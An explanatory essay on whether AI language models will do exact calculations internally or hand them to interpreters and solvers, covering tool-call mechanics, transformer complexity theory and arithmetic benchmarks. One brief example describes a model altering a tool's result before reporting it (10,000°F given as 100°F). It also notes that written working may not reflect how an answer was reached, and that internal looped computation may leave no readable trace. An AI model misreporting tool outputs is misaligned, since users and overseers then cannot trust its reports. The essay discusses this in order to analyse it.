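# Will advanced AI call external tools for calculation or calculate internally?

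## Three places where a model's calculation can happen

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. People ask these systems for answers that require exact calculation, such as an invoice total, the shortest delivery route or the load on a beam. The model can pass the calculation to an ordinary program or do it itself. The program is either a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written, or a solver, which handles one class of problem, such as linear equations or route search.

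Engineers and researchers disagree about how models will mostly calculate as they improve. Some forecast delegation, in which the model chooses and specifies a calculation and an outside program carries it out. Others forecast absorption, in which models come to do for themselves the calculations they once handed over. The answer matters for what AI systems can do and for oversight, because anyone who wants to check a calculation has to know where it took place.

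### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Virtual Machinations* (2024), the computer scientist Erik Meijer describes the core of a model as a single function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and calls the function again, until it picks a special stop token or the output reaches its limit.

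One run of this function is called a forward pass. The model converts the tokens into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed number of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The number of layers is the same whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or a hard multiplication, which limits how many steps can build on earlier ones within a single pass.

A model can get around the ceiling by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so every later pass can use a result once it is in the text. Intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that what a model took in during training is like a hazy recollection, while the text in front of it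 is more like working memory.

### One multiplication by three routes

Take 4,817 × 6,392, which makes 30,790,264.

Suppose first that the user wants the answer at once, with no working, and that the model's vocabulary cuts numbers into groups of three digits, as some do. The model has to write 30, then 790, then 264. School multiplication goes the other way, from right to left, because that is the direction in which carries travel:

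- 817 × 392 = 320,264, so write 264 and carry 320.
- 4 × 392 + 817 × 6 + 320 = 6,790, so write 790 and carry 6.
- 4 × 6 + 6 = 30.

The 30 comes first, and it already includes a carry from the middle group. A rough estimate is enough for the 30, since 4.8 × 6.4 is a little under 31. The 790 is harder because it depends on three separate products, and the network has to get all of them exactly right without writing any of them down. The answer takes several forward passes, one for each token, but none of them outputs an intermediate result, so a reader sees only the eight digits of the answer.

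On the second route the model writes its working out:

- 4,817 × 6,000 = 28,902,000
- 4,817 × 300 = 1,445,100
- 4,817 × 90 = 433,530
- 4,817 × 2 = 9,634

Then it adds the four lines. Each line is a much smaller problem than the whole, and the model can read the products back from the text when it adds them. An error in the third line, such as 433,350, would make the answer wrong, but a person checking the working could find it.

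On the third route, the model writes `print(4817 * 6392)`, and a Python interpreter runs the line and returns 30790264. The interpreter does all the multiplication, but the model still has to copy both numbers correctly and pick the right operation. If it typed 6329 instead of 6392, the result would be wrong even though the interpreter multiplied correctly.

### How a tool call works

In the third route, the model makes a tool call, which is text requesting an outside program. Before the model can make one, the surrounding software has to put a description of the available tools into the model's context, the text the model works from. *ToolOrchestra*, a 2025 project that trains a small model to pick among tools, describes every tool in the same format, from simple functions to other language models. Each has a name, a description and a list of the arguments it accepts.

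1. The model writes the request, token by token, in the agreed format. At this point it is text like any other, and nothing has run.
2. The software recognises the end of the request and halts generation. In Meijer's version the signal is a closing bracket. His example shows why the halt matters: asked about the weather in Palo Alto, the model writes a call to the weather tool and goes straight on to invent the tool's reply. The software throws the invention away.
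3. The software passes the request to the outside program. For code this usually means a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little harm. The programmer Simon Willison described Claude's in September 2025 as a container on a server that runs shell commands, Python and Node.js.
4. The software inserts the result into the context and restarts the model, which reads 30790264 as it would read any other tokens.

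In the last step, the model can misreport the tool's result. In another of Meijer's examples, the weather tool returns 10,000°F and the model reports 100°F. That might be welcome if the thermometer is broken, but changing the output of a multiplication to something more plausible defeats the purpose of calling the tool. Meijer's remedy, modeled on processor registers, is for the software to store each result under a name. The model handles only the names and the user sees the value at the end, so the model could report a product it had never read.

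The idea of connecting a neural network to a program is older than chatbots. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter of 2016 needed its own complicated architecture to learn to execute programs, and a 2019 project that gave Google's BERT model a calculator had to define a limited set of arithmetic operations for it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote fluently but was unreliable at arithmetic. People who followed AI forecasting soon asked whether such a model could query a calculator instead of working out addition from scratch.

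Answers came within about three years. Program-aided language models, from late 2022, wrote their reasoning as Python code and had an interpreter run it. ReAct, from the same months, alternated written reasoning with actions. In early 2023, Toolformer had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) places ReAct and Toolformer at the start of what has become a central line of work on AI agents. The big change from 2016 was that a model that writes text can use any program that accepts text, without a new architecture for each tool.

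### Who calculates, and who can read the steps

In March 2026 the company Percepta published a demonstration in which a transformer, the standard network design behind language models, runs computer programs without an outside interpreter. Tzamos (2026) argues in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that this makes calculation more open to inspection. Execution within the model shows every intermediate step, whereas a model that calls a tool hands off control and gets back an answer without the steps that produced it. Two weeks later, in *The Internalization of Computation*, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack (2026) welcomed the demonstration but disagreed about inspection. With today's agents "you can watch the tool calls", he wrote, and inspection will get harder as execution moves inside the model.

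They disagree because they confuse what executes the calculation with whether a person can read the steps. Percepta's model writes an execution trace, a step-by-step record of the program's state, as a stream of tokens. The calculation happens inside the model, but a person can still read its steps, as with the four partial products. Spivack describes the program as running inside the model's forward pass, and his worry would follow if the model did not also write out the steps.

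Tzamos also overstates his case. The outside program in the multiplication example is one line of Python, which anyone can read and run again. His traces are readable in principle, but they can be so long that in practice another program would have to read them. He reports more than 30,000 tokens a second and a famously hard Sudoku solved in just under three minutes, which at that speed would take about five million tokens.

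All four combinations exist:

| | A person can read the steps | A person cannot read the steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model executes | Partial products in a chain of thought; an execution trace | An immediate answer with no written working |
| An outside program executes | A short script with its code and output on record | A call to another neural network that returns only a result |

One weakness of readable working is that it may not be the calculation that produced the answer. A model could reach a number first and write the steps afterwards. This is less of a problem in arithmetic, because a reader can check each line regardless of how it was produced.

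### The case for delegation

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, states the delegation view most plainly in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (2025), a response to Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The paper set off a debate about whether language models can solve large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. Brooker finds that question interesting, but he cares more about whether a system that includes a language model can solve the puzzle. Such systems have been able to for several generations of models, because the models can write a program to do it.

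Brooker gives two reasons for combining models with tools. The first is that the combined systems can do things that models alone "will never be able to do", but predictions of this kind about future models have often been wrong. The second is stronger: a system does the same job far more cheaply, even where the model could manage alone. Better arithmetic in the model would not remove that reason unless the model's cost also fell. Brooker adds that tools give a model access to decades of work on algorithms. In one of his examples, an Amazon product, a language model extracts rules and facts from documents. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks them for contradictions.

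One objection to hand-made solvers comes from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human insight built in. On that reading, hand-made solvers will be replaced next. Brooker replies that Sutton warned against building in how people think they think, whereas an interpreter is just a more efficient way to compute. This seems right for Python. It is less clearly right for solvers whose search rules encode human guesswork, and Brooker concedes in a footnote that some solvers may do this.

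Reliability also matters. In October 2024, when Anthropic first let Claude run code, its *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* promised "mathematically precise and reproducible" answers. The same code run on the same data will normally give the same result, but no one can promise that of text sampled from a probability distribution.

Meijer's view is closer to Brooker's than to absorption, although his term for a model with tools, "neural computer", suggests the opposite. In his analogy, the tools are the computer's instruction set. The model is the branch predictor, the component of a processor that guesses which instruction will come next, and the instructions run outside it.

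Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described an ideal that goes further: "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with access to every imaginable tool (BigDATAwire, 2025). He added that OpenAI was not about to ship it. Karpathy's "cognitive core" would also be small, with perhaps a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and would look up most facts instead of storing them. But he told Patel that it should keep the algorithms and strategies of problem-solving, and even some facts, because a model that looks up everything "can't think in your head". So his proposal supports moving memory out of the model but leaves open whether the model or a tool should do the multiplication.

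Such a core may also be impossible. Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* (2025) that reasoning may depend on the examples the designers would strip out, and it may also need many parameters. Something similar could be true of arithmetic. A model that could not estimate 4,817 × 6,392 could not notice that it had sent the interpreter a wrong digit.

### The case for absorption

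Tzamos argues that a model that hands every exact computation to an interpreter still cannot compute, just as humans still cannot fly after building aeroplanes. He opens by claiming that models can hardly multiply two numbers unaided. This is his company's own description, and his argument needs only the weaker premise that models are unreliable over long calculations. He concludes that a system that cannot compute cannot truly internalise what computation is. This is the most ambitious and least supported step in his argument. He names no task that a model with an external interpreter would fail and a model with a built-in one would pass.

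Spivack has a more concrete reason for building an interpreter into the model. Developers train a network by tracing each error back through the arithmetic that produced it and adjusting the weights, the network's parameters, along the way. They can't trace errors through an ordinary outside interpreter, but he argues that they could through a built-in one, so the learned and exact parts of a model could adapt to each other. He admits that nobody has yet shown how to train such a component into a large model. Developers can also teach tool use without tracing errors through the tool. *ToolOrchestra* does so with reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole sequence of reasoning and calls according to how it turns out.

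Spivack is unusual in giving dates. He expects wrapping models in tools to remain central to the field for another two to three years, and agents to contain much of their own execution machinery in three to five. Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* reports Kilpatrick's view that models will absorb their scaffolding, the software that organises their work, within about 12 months. His forecast is sooner but concerns a different change, because a model could absorb its scaffolding and still call Python for every calculation.

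### What would tell the forecasts apart

If the delegation forecast is right, better models will keep sending exact calculations to external tools, and developers will focus on tool choice and the accuracy of requests. The forecast would be less credible if newer models with access to an interpreter called it less often on the same problems without becoming less accurate, slower or more expensive.

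The absorption forecast implies that unaided models will manage increasingly long exact calculations, that working products will stop using solvers, and that someone will release a large general model with execution built in. It would count against the forecast if models kept making errors beyond a certain length, however capable they were, or if they kept calling Python for calculations they could do alone. High scores without tools show only that absorption could happen, though they are easy to mistake for absorption itself.

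In the mixed view, a model does small calculations internally and sends large ones to external tools. In a 2025 podcast clip transcribed in Gallardo's *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks what to leave as a tool and what to put into "the main brain", but he doesn't answer the question. He says the body separates the two for humans, but the line can blur for a digital system. He wonders, for example, whether the ability to play chess belongs in the main model or in a separate chess program that it calls.

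The mixed view holds only if the size of a calculation predicts where it happens. A model with free access to an interpreter would add 3 and 5 itself and send out a thousand-row spreadsheet, with 4,817 × 6,392 somewhere near the border. Both camps dispute this. Brooker would send out even counting and summing, because ordinary code does them so efficiently. Tzamos would bring the largest jobs inside the model, because he expects his method to help most with long mechanical runs.

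## What theory says a model can compute alone and what a tool adds

If the size of a calculation decides whether a model does it internally or calls a tool, mathematics may help locate the threshold. Theorists have worked out which problems a transformer can solve in a single forward pass, how much more it can solve by writing out intermediate steps, and what a tool adds. The results about transformers alone are solid within their stated limits. The theorems about tools are newer, and some prove less than their wording suggests.

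### Why a forward pass is shallow

Each layer of the model processes every token at the same time but needs the output of the layer below. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

Circuits have the same trade-off. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that such circuits can reproduce whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers does in one pass. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have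 on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, enough to identify any position in the text.

Earlier proofs showed that transformers are Turing complete, meaning able to run any computer program, but only if their numbers are infinitely precise. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that small differences in assumptions like this one can change the results significantly. Real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so limited precision is the more realistic assumption.

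TC⁰ is still a large class. It is known to include whole-number multiplication, because a circuit can form all the partial products at once and add them in a constant number of stages. So the bound does not prevent a model from answering 4,817 × 6,392 immediately, or even multiplying two fifty-digit numbers. If a model fails at this, the cause is something other than the bound, most likely what the model learned.

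The bound matters for problems in which each step needs the result of the last. Suppose someone lines up five labelled cups and reads out a long list of swaps. It is easy to find in parallel whether the number of swaps was odd or even, since that only takes counting. Finding where each cup ended up is harder, because every swap acts on the order that the previous one left. This is a standard case of state tracking, or keeping an exact record of something that changes through a sequence of operations. Theorists widely believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal's list of excluded problems includes planning and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Theorists can prove that planning is excluded, but excluding the cup problem or the logical formulas depends on unproved conjectures about complexity classes, which most of the field accepts.

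Merrill and Sabharwal's bound concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, which can be very long. A network could merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds of merging and a million take about twenty. A model with 100 layers might therefore handle very long sequences of swaps before it ran out of layers. The bound also stops applying once a model can read its own earlier output.

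### Written steps and loops

Writing out intermediate steps raises this limit. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer that writes T steps can do up to T computations in series.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes this exact by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In a Turing machine, a control unit with a finite number of states reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. The transformer can imitate t steps of the machine in t written steps. Its text records only the changes to the tape, so it has to work out what a given cell contains now. The construction therefore gives each number its own direction in space, which allows attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look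 back at earlier tokens, to find an exact match.

How much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n | Every state-tracking problem with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
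| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems with a polynomial-time algorithm |

The last row covers nearly everything that people use computers to calculate exactly. The proof changes the architecture in some ways, such as using an idealised form of attention, and it shows that suitable weights exist but not how to find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is probably intractable in practice.

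Padding cannot replace real intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) observes that a transformer run a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy on a task cannot exceed that of the best shallow circuit. This also partly rules out getting around the limit by accepting approximate answers. To exceed that accuracy, a chain of thought must contain tokens that build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input. In the paper's tests, open-weight reasoning models fell back to the baseline without their chain of thought, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

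A loop can do the same job without text. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, took a transformer's whole output, a grid of numbers, and fed it back in as the next input. Part of the grid serves as a scratchpad, part as memory and part as a list of commands. A program counter holds the address of the next command. Each trip through the network then runs one command:

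1. Copy the command at the program counter's address into the scratchpad, followed by the data it refers to.
2. Subtract one value from the other and write the result back to memory.
3. If the result is zero or less, jump to the address given in the command. Otherwise move on to the next command.

This single command, known as SUBLEQ, is enough to write any program. For instance, a program can add a to b by subtracting a from a cell holding zero, which leaves −a, and then subtracting that cell from b. The networks have at most 13 layers however long the program is, but programs that run longer need more passes through the loop. With a richer command that can also multiply matrices, Giannou and colleagues emulated a calculator and a small linear algebra library. They set the weights by hand, without any training.

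*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that a looped transformer, which reruns its layers instead of writing out steps, can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can in the same number of iterations. It can do more when the number of iterations is logarithmic. So a model that calculates internally would not have to leave a readable trace, which matters for oversight.

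### What a tool's memory is worth

The clearest theoretical work on tools concerns recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size internal state, whereas a transformer can look back over its whole context. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which tools let a recurrent model compute something it otherwise could not.

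A tool with finite memory and a finite set of commands and replies does not expand what models can compute, because a model with more memory can do the tool's work itself. If the tool's memory can be in |M| different states, the model needs about log₂|M| extra bits. The proof constructs a model that stores the tool's state alongside its own and updates both whenever the original model would have called the tool. Replacing a tool that stores only whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s takes one extra bit.

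Zubić and colleagues sum this up by writing that finite-state tools add "(almost) nothing", which is right about what is computable. The result arguably covers even a Python interpreter, since every physical computer has finite memory and takes its input one symbol at a time. But to do a tool's work internally, a model needs log₂|M| bits of internal state, which is the size of the tool's memory. Replacing a sandbox with one gigabyte of memory would take eight billion bits, plus the rules for updating them, which the theorem counts separately.

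With an unlimited tape that it can read, write and move along, a model acting as a fixed controller can run any program. To check whether two n-bit strings are equal, a recurrent model without a tool needs at least 2ⁿ internal states, while one small controller with a tape can handle every n. The model must be able to use the tape throughout the computation. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), which formalises tool use for the same family of models, calls this the interactive setting and distinguishes it from a single tool call.

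But the tape only stores symbols, and the controller still determines every step of the calculation, so using a tape is quite different from delegating the calculation to a tool. A transformer that writes out its reasoning already has this kind of storage until it fills its context window, the maximum text it can work from.

### Guessing a random function

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) present what they call the first formal proof that tools fundamentally expand a language model's capabilities. "Tool-integrated reasoning" is the usual term for written reasoning interleaved with tool calls and their results. Lin and Xu build on an argument that training a text-only model by reinforcement learning can change how often it produces a solution but cannot add solutions it had no chance of producing before. They aim to show that giving the model a tool can add such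 solutions.

Their first theorem uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new input with m random bits and gives the same answer whenever that input is repeated. A model with access to the box can query it and copy the answer, while a model without access must guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Suppose m is 20 and the model with the tool writes a particular correct solution 90 per cent of the time. The unaided model then writes the same text with probability 0.9 ÷ 1,048,576, which is less than one in a million. If a solution counts as reachable only when its probability exceeds a threshold between these two figures, such as one in a thousand, only the model with the tool can reach it. For m = 256, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 10⁷⁷.

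The proof works for a random oracle, but it has little to do with calculation. No short program computes a random function, so a Python interpreter could not compute one without the table of values either. The tool in the theorem helps because it provides information that the model lacks and could not work out by reasoning longer, as a thermometer or a private database does.

Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealisation of practical hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Unlike the oracle, SHA-256 has a published recipe, which puts each block of input through 64 rounds of additions, bit shifts and logical operations on 32-bit numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's result on written steps implies that a transformer can follow such a recipe in text. It would have to write thousands of tokens without an error, which is a serious practical obstacle, but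 its chance of success is no longer 2⁻²⁵⁶. Lin and Xu themselves go on to ask whether a text-only model could simulate the computation in words.

### The ten-million-step loop

A model can write a program for a long calculation in far fewer tokens than it would need to write out every step. In Python, a loop that checks every number up to ten million takes two lines and a few dozen tokens, and raising the limit to ten billion barely changes the program. A model that does the same work in writing has to go through the numbers one at a time.

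If each written check takes 20 tokens, the whole loop takes 200 million tokens. A context window of 256,000 tokens, the example size Kolaitis and Sengupta give, would be full after 12,800 checks. Even at the 30,000 tokens a second that Tzamos reports for Percepta's model, the loop would take nearly two hours. An ordinary interpreter runs ten million simple checks in about a second.

Lin and Xu turn this contrast into a second theorem. They call a strategy feasible if a model has some chance of carrying it out within a token budget B, which covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. As they word the theorem, there is a single problem size at which, for any budget, the model with a tool has feasible strategies that the text-only model lacks. No such size exists, because a large enough budget lets the text-only model handle any given size. The loop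 to ten million, for example, is too long for a budget of 256,000 tokens but fits into one of 201 million.

The proof uses the right order, fixing the budget first and then choosing a problem too large for it. The slip is therefore easy to repair, but the repaired theorem is weaker than the printed one. Its limit rises whenever context windows grow. The software around the model can also raise the limit by deleting old text, since this loop needs only the current number and the result so far. The comparison of length still holds, because the written version of an algorithm gets longer with every step, while the program for it hardly does.

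The condition "the same algorithm" matters because Lin and Xu count two solutions as one strategy only if they share a core algorithm. If the loop adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000, a model can instead use the formula n(n + 1)/2 and write 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. For many problems no such shortcut is known, but that doesn't prove that none exists. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that theorists have established few lower bounds on how long a chain of thought must be.

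The claim that a program has constant length also assumes that its data is already stored where the code can read it. Another of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single call to a numerical library solves. The call is short only because the matrix is already stored in a variable called A. If the user had pasted the matrix into the conversation, its million entries would take at least a million tokens, and the model would need about as many again to copy them into its code. Both count towards the budget by Lin and Xu's definition. Using the tool would still take far fewer tokens than elimination by hand, which requires about n³/3 multiplications, or 333 million, but the number of tokens would now grow with the problem.

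When the data are in a file that the interpreter can open, as is normal with a large spreadsheet, the program is short. The model can then get an exact answer about data it has never read, which may be the paper's best argument for delegation.

### Facts take up room, rules hardly any

Another group of theorems concerns what a model has to store. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, consider facts such as a person's birthplace, with no pattern that would let anyone derive one from another. A network with P parameters of b bits each can take at most 2 to the power bP different forms. To be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least one form for each set. It follows that

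P ≥ (number of people ÷ b) × (sum over the attributes of log₂ of the number of possible values).

Houliston and colleagues tested this on invented biographies with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Those four facts contain about 31 bits per person, or just under 8 bits each. Earlier measurements suggest that language models store about 2 bits per parameter, so each fact would need roughly four parameters. The small networks in this test needed about eight parameters per fact.

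Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer of at most eight layers that answers questions by querying a database. It recognises which attribute the question is about, writes the start of a query, copies the name into it and then copies the value that comes back. The number of attributes is the only property of the database that affects the transformer's size, so it doesn't have to grow as people are added. They also taught new facts to existing models of up to eight billion parameters. Storing the facts in the weights damaged the models' general language ability, especially in the smaller ones, while learning to use the database left it almost intact. The drawback is that a model using the database has to write a query every time it looks something up.

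*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025), a paper on helping small models check their own answers, applies this reasoning to arithmetic. The model must judge whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. The paper argues that any learning algorithm that does this almost perfectly must store on the order of M³ bits about its training examples, and that a tool reduces this to zero. When M is 1,000, the full list of true and false sums has about two billion entries.

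Addition follows a rule, so a learning algorithm that ignored its training data and always produced an adding circuit would make no mistakes and store nothing about the examples. The bound therefore cannot hold for every learning algorithm, contrary to the lemma. In their appendix, Kang and colleagues describe it as applying when a model "directly memorizes" the table, and they call the setting idealised. Their pilot test also suggests that models do something other than memorise. A model with three billion parameters, reasoning step by step, stayed reliable at checking sums as the number of terms rose to ten. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten three-digit numbers, far too many to store.

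The counting argument for facts gives a lower bound of zero parameters for addition, because there is only one correct addition table to learn. A network that stores birthplaces must instead be ready for any assignment of places to people. Houliston and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they made relatives in their biographies share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, and the networks needed fewer parameters as the pattern grew stronger. The researchers also point out that in mathematics the line between a fact and a rule is often unclear. The title of a later version of their work, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, correctly limits the claim to memory. The proof gives a reason to look up a birthplace rather than store it, but that reason doesn't apply to calculating 4,817 × 6,392.

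### What training finds and what is cheapest

The proofs show that some transformer can carry out any practical algorithm, given enough written steps or enough passes through a loop, so nothing in principle prevents a model from calculating internally. Calling a tool is shorter, and the difference grows with the number of steps in the calculation, at least when no shortcut is known and the data are outside the model's context.

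A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. People had to write the looped computer's weights themselves, for example. Access to a tool likewise does not ensure that a model will learn to use it. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments with small networks, all the networks in one group could query a database, but those trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised the answers instead and did badly on databases they had not seen. Networks trained on more facts learned to write proper queries, which also worked on new databases.

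The proofs count the layers, bits and tokens a calculation needs and describe how those counts grow with its size. They don't determine whether calculating internally or calling a tool is more efficient for a calculation of a given size, because that also depends on how often the model makes mistakes, how long a tool call takes and what each token costs. The growth rates are almost no help for a calculation as small as multiplying two four-digit numbers.

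## How well models calculate without tools

Researchers have measured four-digit multiplication directly. In July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, reported how often 13 models got such products right when they had to answer at once. They showed each model ten solved examples, switched off its written reasoning and set it 1,000 problems. They did the same with expressions of five to seven nested operations, where most steps need the result of an earlier one. Some of the scores:

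| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Going by these figures, the best models would multiply 4,817 by 6,392 correctly nearly every time without writing out any steps. Percepta's claim in March 2026 that models can hardly multiply two numbers unaided is inconsistent with these results.

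Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy drops from 99.3 to 18.9 per cent when the operations are nested. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, because circuits can multiply in parallel, whereas they have to evaluate a nested expression step by step. But seven steps are far too few to use up the layers of a large network, so the drop probably reflects what the model learned rather than the limit on what it can compute in a single pass.

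Two of the highest scores call for some caution. Qwen3.5-397B scored only 90.6 per cent on multiplication when run locally instead of through a commercial provider. GPT-5.5 scored more than four times as high as GPT-5.2 on nested operations, but neither model's interface lets a researcher write the start of its answer. Baherwani and colleagues warn that this restriction may have introduced selection effects for both models and for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the scored answers may have included written reasoning.

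### Where long sums go wrong

Errors that are rare with four-digit numbers become more common with longer ones. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, February 2026) tested models on addition, using 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asking for only the sum. It covered models from 2024 and 2025, namely Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code interpreter.

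Every model without an interpreter became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. The marking was lenient, since a response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Bie and colleagues do not report how much the models reasoned before answering, so the scores may mix immediate answers with ones that followed some working.

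Most of the mistakes were of two kinds, and the sum 4,817 + 6,392 = 11,209 can illustrate both.

In a misalignment error, the model adds two numbers as if the digits of one were in the wrong columns. For 4,817 + 6,392, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 48,170 + 6,392 = 54,562. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places.

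The other kind, a close carry error, happens in a column that adds up to exactly 9 or 10. In the example, the units make 7 + 2 = 9, which should not produce a carry. A model that carries anyway writes 11,219. The tens make 1 + 9 = 10, which should produce a carry, and a model that misses it writes 11,109. These columns are the hardest for a model that writes from left to right, because a small error in estimating the digits further right is enough to add or drop a carry.

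Carrying mistakes and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

How a model's software splits numbers into tokens seems to affect how well the model aligns their digits. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so a number whose length is not a multiple of three ends in a shorter group. It was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. But uneven groups can't be the only cause of misalignment, because the Gemini models appear to read digits one at a time and misaligned numbers even more often.

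### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model has probability p of making a carry error in each borderline column, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

For random digits, about 19 per cent of columns are borderline, so adding two 50-digit numbers involves about 9.5 of them. If a model gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, its chance of a correct answer is 0.99 to the power 9.5, or about 91 per cent. That chance falls to 83 per cent for 100 digits and 15 per cent for 1,000.

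Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, which are typically about 75 digits long. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, so the evidence for the pattern comes from where the first error fell, not from that rate. If errors are independent, a model should make a predictable number of correct carries before its first mistake. The prediction was close for most models, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last borderline column.

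If the pattern holds, a model with any per-digit error rate above zero will be unreliable at adding long enough numbers. But a model with a tenth of the error rate can add numbers about ten times as long with the same chance of success. That may be good enough in practice, because few people need to add 1,000-digit numbers.

With a code interpreter, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, usually by running a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from sums where it didn't use the interpreter or miscopied the result. The interpreter handled the carries, but the model still had to decide whether to call it and then copy a number of up to 101 digits.

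### Measuring the load of a multiplication

Multiplication takes many more steps than addition for the same number of digits. Adding two four-digit numbers takes four column sums, while multiplying them by the school method takes sixteen single-digit products, which must then be added.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026) proposed a quick measure of how much work a multiplication takes. This measure, arithmetic load C, is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits. It is 8 × 8 = 64 for 4,817 × 6,392 and 8 × 3 = 24 for 4,800 × 6,000.

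They set models 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. For each model and format they then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

Here β₀ describes how well the model does on the easiest problems, and β₁, which is negative, describes how quickly its accuracy falls as the load increases. For GPT-5.4 with numbers typed as digits, β₀ is 11.08 and β₁ is −0.161. Its predicted accuracy falls to 50 per cent at a load of about 69 and is 68 per cent for 4,817 × 6,392. GPT-4o's predicted accuracy falls to 50 per cent at a load of 53 and is only 18 per cent for the same problem.

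The measure is crude because it ignores carries, but it explains about half or more of the variation in most fits. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time in every format, so the errors came mainly from the calculation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so Balter and colleagues extended the range to 400. Its accuracy began to fall at a load of around 360, which is roughly that of multiplying two ten-digit numbers, such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each format, while they took minutes. Under the theory of written steps, we would expect more writing to improve accuracy, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra writing from other differences between the models.

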